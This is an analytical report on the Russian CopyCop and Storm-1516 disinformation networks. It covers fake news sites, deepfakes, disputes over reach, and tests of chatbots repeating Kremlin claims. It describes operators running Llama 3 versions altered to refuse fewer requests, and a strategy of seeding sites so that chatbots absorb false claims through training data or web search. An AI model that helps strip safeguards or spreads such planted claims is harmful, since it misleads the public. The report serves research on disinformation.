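Recorded Future gave several reasons to worry about articles that hardly anybody shares. They make a website look like a working newspaper and hide its few targeted stories among thousands of harmless ones. Rewriting also obscures a story's source, so readers may accept a claim that they would have distrusted had they known it came from Russian state media. The articles also compete with real news organizations in search results. Recorded Future concluded that governments, news organizations and AI companies should act against such sites before they find an audience.

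The argument about hidden origins has the best support, because the Gazeta.ru story in the Miami Chronicle is an example of it. Recorded Future gives no rankings or visitor numbers to support the claim about search results.

The argument about credibility is plausible, and Dougan evidently believed it in 2016, but it applies only to people who visit the website. Someone who sees the Highgrove story in a post on X may never open the London Crier, let alone browse its other articles. Measuring the effect would require comparing targeted stories on well-stocked sites with similar stories on nearly empty ones.

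Acting early may make sense even if the benefit is uncertain. Shutting down a fake newspaper with no readers harms few people, and waiting for one to become popular gives its operators time to do damage. But the operators, who registered 120 sites in three days, can easily replace it.

### Deepfakes among the targeted stories

The May report distinguished fairly clearly between AI-generated news and targeted content made by humans. The distinction is less clear in the June report, because two of the new targeted stories relied on videos that were probably deepfakes.

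On May 30, the network's French site Média Alternatif claimed that an Algerian student named Samir Hamdaoui had died in police custody after a pro-Palestinian protest in Paris. The article included a YouTube video of a man telling the story. Recorded Future noticed that he blinked three times in almost three minutes, while people average about twelve blinks a minute. He also barely moved, and the audio showed signs of editing. The video had more than 13,000 views and a social media post promoting the article had over a million, so most of the audience came from accounts that already had followers.

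The other video featured "Eva Lang", an invented journalist who claimed to belong to the German Green party. She accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of helping a Russian steel company evade sanctions. Her face was likely AI-generated, and Recorded Future's linguists thought the speaker was probably not a native German. This video had just over 2,700 views by early June.

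The next deepfake was far more successful, which suggests that AI did more for targeted content than for rewritten news, even though both numbers above are small. In it, a supposed employee of a French car dealership claimed that Olena Zelenska had bought a $4.8 million Bugatti. CBS News' *Deepfake targets Ukraine's first lady Olena Zelenksa with false claim* reports that the video got millions of views, although the man's head hardly moved and he rarely blinked. UNITED24 Media's *Russian disinformation network responsible for fake story of Zelenska's Bugatti purchase* reports an audience of at least 12 million on X alone.

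The story ran on the site Vérité Cachée ("Hidden Truth"). Columbia Journalism Review's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* connects Dougan's network to this site and to France en Colère, where DFRLab found the leftover instructions about Macron. The BBC's *A Bugatti, a first lady and the fake stories aimed at Americans* (2024) also names Dougan as a key figure behind the sites.

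Whether this refutes the June forecast depends on how one reads it. A network that used AI at scale drew a great deal of attention within weeks, but with a single scandal about a famous person, while the forecast was mainly about mass-produced articles. Whether content is rewritten news or targeted predicts its reach much better than whether AI or humans made it.

It is also unclear whether the same people rewrote the news and made the videos. Recorded Future said the Hamdaoui story strongly resembled the work of Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads staged videos and invented scandals. If Storm-1516 was a separate team, it may have produced CopyCop's most successful stories.

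## CopyCop since 2025 and the disagreement about its reach

### Three hundred websites, few of them used

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) attributes more than 300 new websites to the network since January. The firm had already reported 94 of them, which were aimed at Germany's federal election. Most of the others posed as French news outlets. A fictional fact-checking organization called Truefact published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had never used before.

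The total overstates the number of separate fake newspapers. Recorded Future lists about 140 French addresses, but more than 30 are mirrors, copies of one site stored under another site's address so that the content survives if someone takes the original down.

The operators registered 35 American sites on a single day, January 29, 2025. By September, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. Another site posed as a French royalist party, and the analysts found no reference to its address online.

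Recorded Future thinks the operators register sites in batches and leave them idle until they need one for a targeted story. The 29 sites may therefore be in reserve rather than failed. But an idle news site has no regular readers when the operators start using it, so the number of sites is a poor measure of the network's reach.

Even a site without readers can be useful, because other sites and posts can cite it. In June 2025, Green Armenia, which imitated the website of Armenia's Green Party, accused the French nuclear company Orano of colluding with the U.S. government to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports" and linked to Courrier France 24, another CopyCop site, which had run an article two days earlier. Accounts that regularly promote CopyCop's stories then shared both articles.

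### An AI server funded by military intelligence

By 2025 the operators were very likely running their own language models instead of paying a Western AI company for access. Recorded Future suspects they used one of two versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Other developers had altered both versions to refuse fewer requests.

Much of the evidence comes from Dougan. In January 2025 he complained at a roundtable in Moscow that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models with, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. In a French television interview, he showed code for running a model locally. This is good evidence that he used such models, but the identification of the two versions is closer to a guess, based partly on their popularity.

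The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had helped one of the operators obtain the server. The U.S. Treasury supported this account on December 31, 2024, when it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow. According to the Treasury, the GRU gave the center money to build and maintain an AI server and a network of at least 100 websites, and helped pay rent for the apartment that housed the server. The announcement does not include the evidence for these claims. Recorded Future, which had been more cautious in 2024, now judged that Dougan very likely ran the sites with support from the center and the GRU.

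With their own server, the operators no longer risk an AI company closing their account, but they may publish more mistakes. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the new sites still published the model's replies to its operators. One article from February 2025 included text giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Elsewhere on the network, the analysts found a reply asking what format the answer should take.

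Another piece of leftover AI text appeared in an "exclusive" on the site Silver City News about Russia's supposed plans to retaliate for a Ukrainian drone attack. It ended with the note "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". A language model had clearly worked on this targeted story, although in May 2024 Recorded Future had described targeted content as human-produced.

### "Significant" impact or "minimal engagement"

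Recorded Future called CopyCop's impact "significant" compared with that of other Russian networks. It said that the targeted content regularly gets high rates of organic engagement, and that the network's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale and have previously reached Category Five. Two months later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy referred to the "minimal engagement received by CopyCop's posts", but in the same sentence they cited the French agency VIGINUM's finding that the operation had already achieved very high visibility.

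Neither firm supports its verdict with figures. Recorded Future's 2024 reports gave view counts for several stories, but its 2025 report gives none. It also doesn't list which stories reached which category or explain how the analysts separated real users from fake ones. Graphika's case study contains no engagement figures for CopyCop either.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each firm counts as CopyCop. In 2024 Recorded Future used the name for a network of websites and mentioned Storm-1516 separately. In 2025 it treated CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network. It now counted the staged videos and the influencers who spread them toward CopyCop's impact, although many of the stories had begun elsewhere.

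Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mainly describe imitation news sites filled with AI-written text, but the VIGINUM report they cite is about Storm-1516, so the two halves of their sentence are about different things.

Using one name for the websites and the videos is reasonable if the same organization pays for both. But it makes it harder to tell how much of the reach comes from AI-rewritten news.

### VIGINUM's 77 operations

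VIGINUM monitors foreign digital interference for the French government. Its May 2025 report, published by its parent body SGDSN, examines 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025 that the agency attributes to Storm-1516. Each operation pushed a particular false story, and VIGINUM traced who posted it first, which media repeated it and who then amplified it. The agency treats CopyCop as a separate network that works closely with Storm-1516.

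Most of the stories began outside CopyCop's websites. In 45 of the 77 operations, throwaway social media accounts, often posing as whistleblowers, posted the story first. CopyCop's sites or accounts published first in at least 18. The sites nearly always repeated stories that had started elsewhere, sometimes posting them on more than a hundred addresses at once. More than half of the operations probably used amateur actors, on screen or as voices.

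The operators also paid for distribution. The South African, a website, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. The owner of a large X account admitted receiving $100 to post a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States. VIGINUM found that foreign media had repeated at least half of the stories before the amplifiers spread them, and it is highly confident that the operators paid such outlets.

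These payments complicate Recorded Future's use of the Breakout Scale. A story reaches Category Four when mainstream media amplify it, which normally suggests that an editor found it credible or interesting. If the operators bought the article, its publication mostly shows that they could pay €620. People who follow a paid influencer may still be real, and their likes and reposts would count as organic engagement.

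VIGINUM concluded that several stories had reached a very large audience in Western countries and Russia. *Storm-1516*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, reports this as "many" stories. The difference matters because Recorded Future also makes claims about how often the network succeeds, with the words "regularly" and "routinely". Checking these claims requires knowing how many stories failed, and a story that nobody noticed is less likely to be among VIGINUM's 77.

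The French findings fit Recorded Future's own finding in 2024 that some targeted stories spread widely while the rewritten news around them drew little response. The French findings do not suggest that the rewritten news has found an audience since then.

### Do readers find the AI articles convincing?

Low engagement can mean that people read the articles and were not convinced, or that hardly anyone read them. A survey can separate the two explanations by giving people the articles to read. Linvill and Warren did this with Morgan Wack and Carl Ehrett in *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study in the journal PNAS Nexus.

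They returned to DCWeekly and compared the site before and after it switched to AI in September 2023. After the switch, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects.

In a survey experiment, participants read articles from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so output grew without a loss of persuasiveness.

This result suggests that CopyCop's rewritten news is more likely to get little response because it has few readers than because AI writes it badly. The result also partly supports the January 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues that AI would make propaganda cheaper and more persuasive. AI increased DCWeekly's output without clearly making its articles more persuasive.

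The comparison is limited because DCWeekly's operators began drawing on Fox News when they adopted AI, so the source material changed along with the method. Survey participants also read what researchers give them, whereas someone scrolling through X can ignore the same material. It is still unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion, as DiResta (2026) also notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

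### False claims in chatbots

Recorded Future also warned in 2025 that CopyCop's articles could influence AI models even if few people visit its websites. AI companies might include the articles in their training data, or a chatbot might find them while searching the web for an answer. A false story that appears on CopyCop's sites, in African media and in posts by pro-Russian journalists could look as if several independent sources had confirmed it. Dougan has said publicly that influencing AI models is one of his aims. If he succeeds, social media engagement figures would leave out an important part of the network's reach.

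The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the disinformation risk of news sites, tested two models in 2026. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, did so in 71%.

In answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time. The figures for Mistral were 20% and 48%. When GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, one of Mistral's answers was an unqualified yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from repeating the claim as fact to finding no evidence for it.

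GDI deliberately built difficult questions from data voids, which are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media hardly mention. A chatbot that searches for news about Volnoye may find only the Russian version. The 70% figure therefore applies to a known weak spot and is poor evidence of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda.

In an earlier study, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The researchers found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models by flooding the web, and suggested that data voids explained the references. The two studies used different models and questions,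 so the gap between 5% and 70% doesn't show that chatbots have become worse.

GDI also tried blocking 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. In a comparison of 34 matched answers, the search results included sites on the list for 30 answers without the block and only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the result does not support the idea that removing such sites is enough.

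The test also provides little evidence about CopyCop in particular. Claude traced the Volnoye claim to TASS and Sputnik, which are openly Russian state media. To show that chatbots draw on CopyCop's sites, a researcher would have to find a chatbot repeating a false claim that had appeared only on those sites.

### Storm-1516 in 2026

AI now plays a larger part in the videos as well. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for Storm-1516's campaigns in the first quarter of 2026, over ten a day, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. More than 40% of the stories in them aimed to weaken support for Ukraine, and about a third concerned elections abroad. One post with an invented story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, got at least 2.3 million views, but one post is not evidence of how many views the typical video got.

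Another false story linked French president Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. It appeared on a fake news site under a real reporter's name and photo, and had more than a million views when the site was shut down later that day. A pro-Russian account reposted it first, followed by accounts that VIGINUM believes were paid. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that the operators had prepared 91 earlier fake articles in the reporter's name to make the story credible. This supports Recorded Future's view that filler articles serve as cover for targeted stories, though it doesn't show that many people read the filler articles.

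The operators also kept targeting elections. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) describes Storm-1516 as one of the most active Russian operations. In September, Graphika reported on a Russia-aligned operation that targeted candidates in the U.S. midterms as well as German state elections.

Two other operations show how AI-assisted propaganda can reach the public without a large network of websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one, both of which had used ChatGPT. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated them five and four on a six-point impact scale, on which few earlier operations had scored above two. The Russians ran a supposed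 research center whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also spread fake documents and audio clips. In one clip, a supposed water company employee warned that the Bolivian government would cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Their own social media comments got little response. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article from Recorded Future's news service, reports that OpenAI wrote that both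 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. False fronts don't always find an audience, however. In August, OpenAI had exposed a Russia-linked group promoting another supposed research body, the International Burke Institute, and Fortune (2026) reports that posts from its individual accounts got few views.
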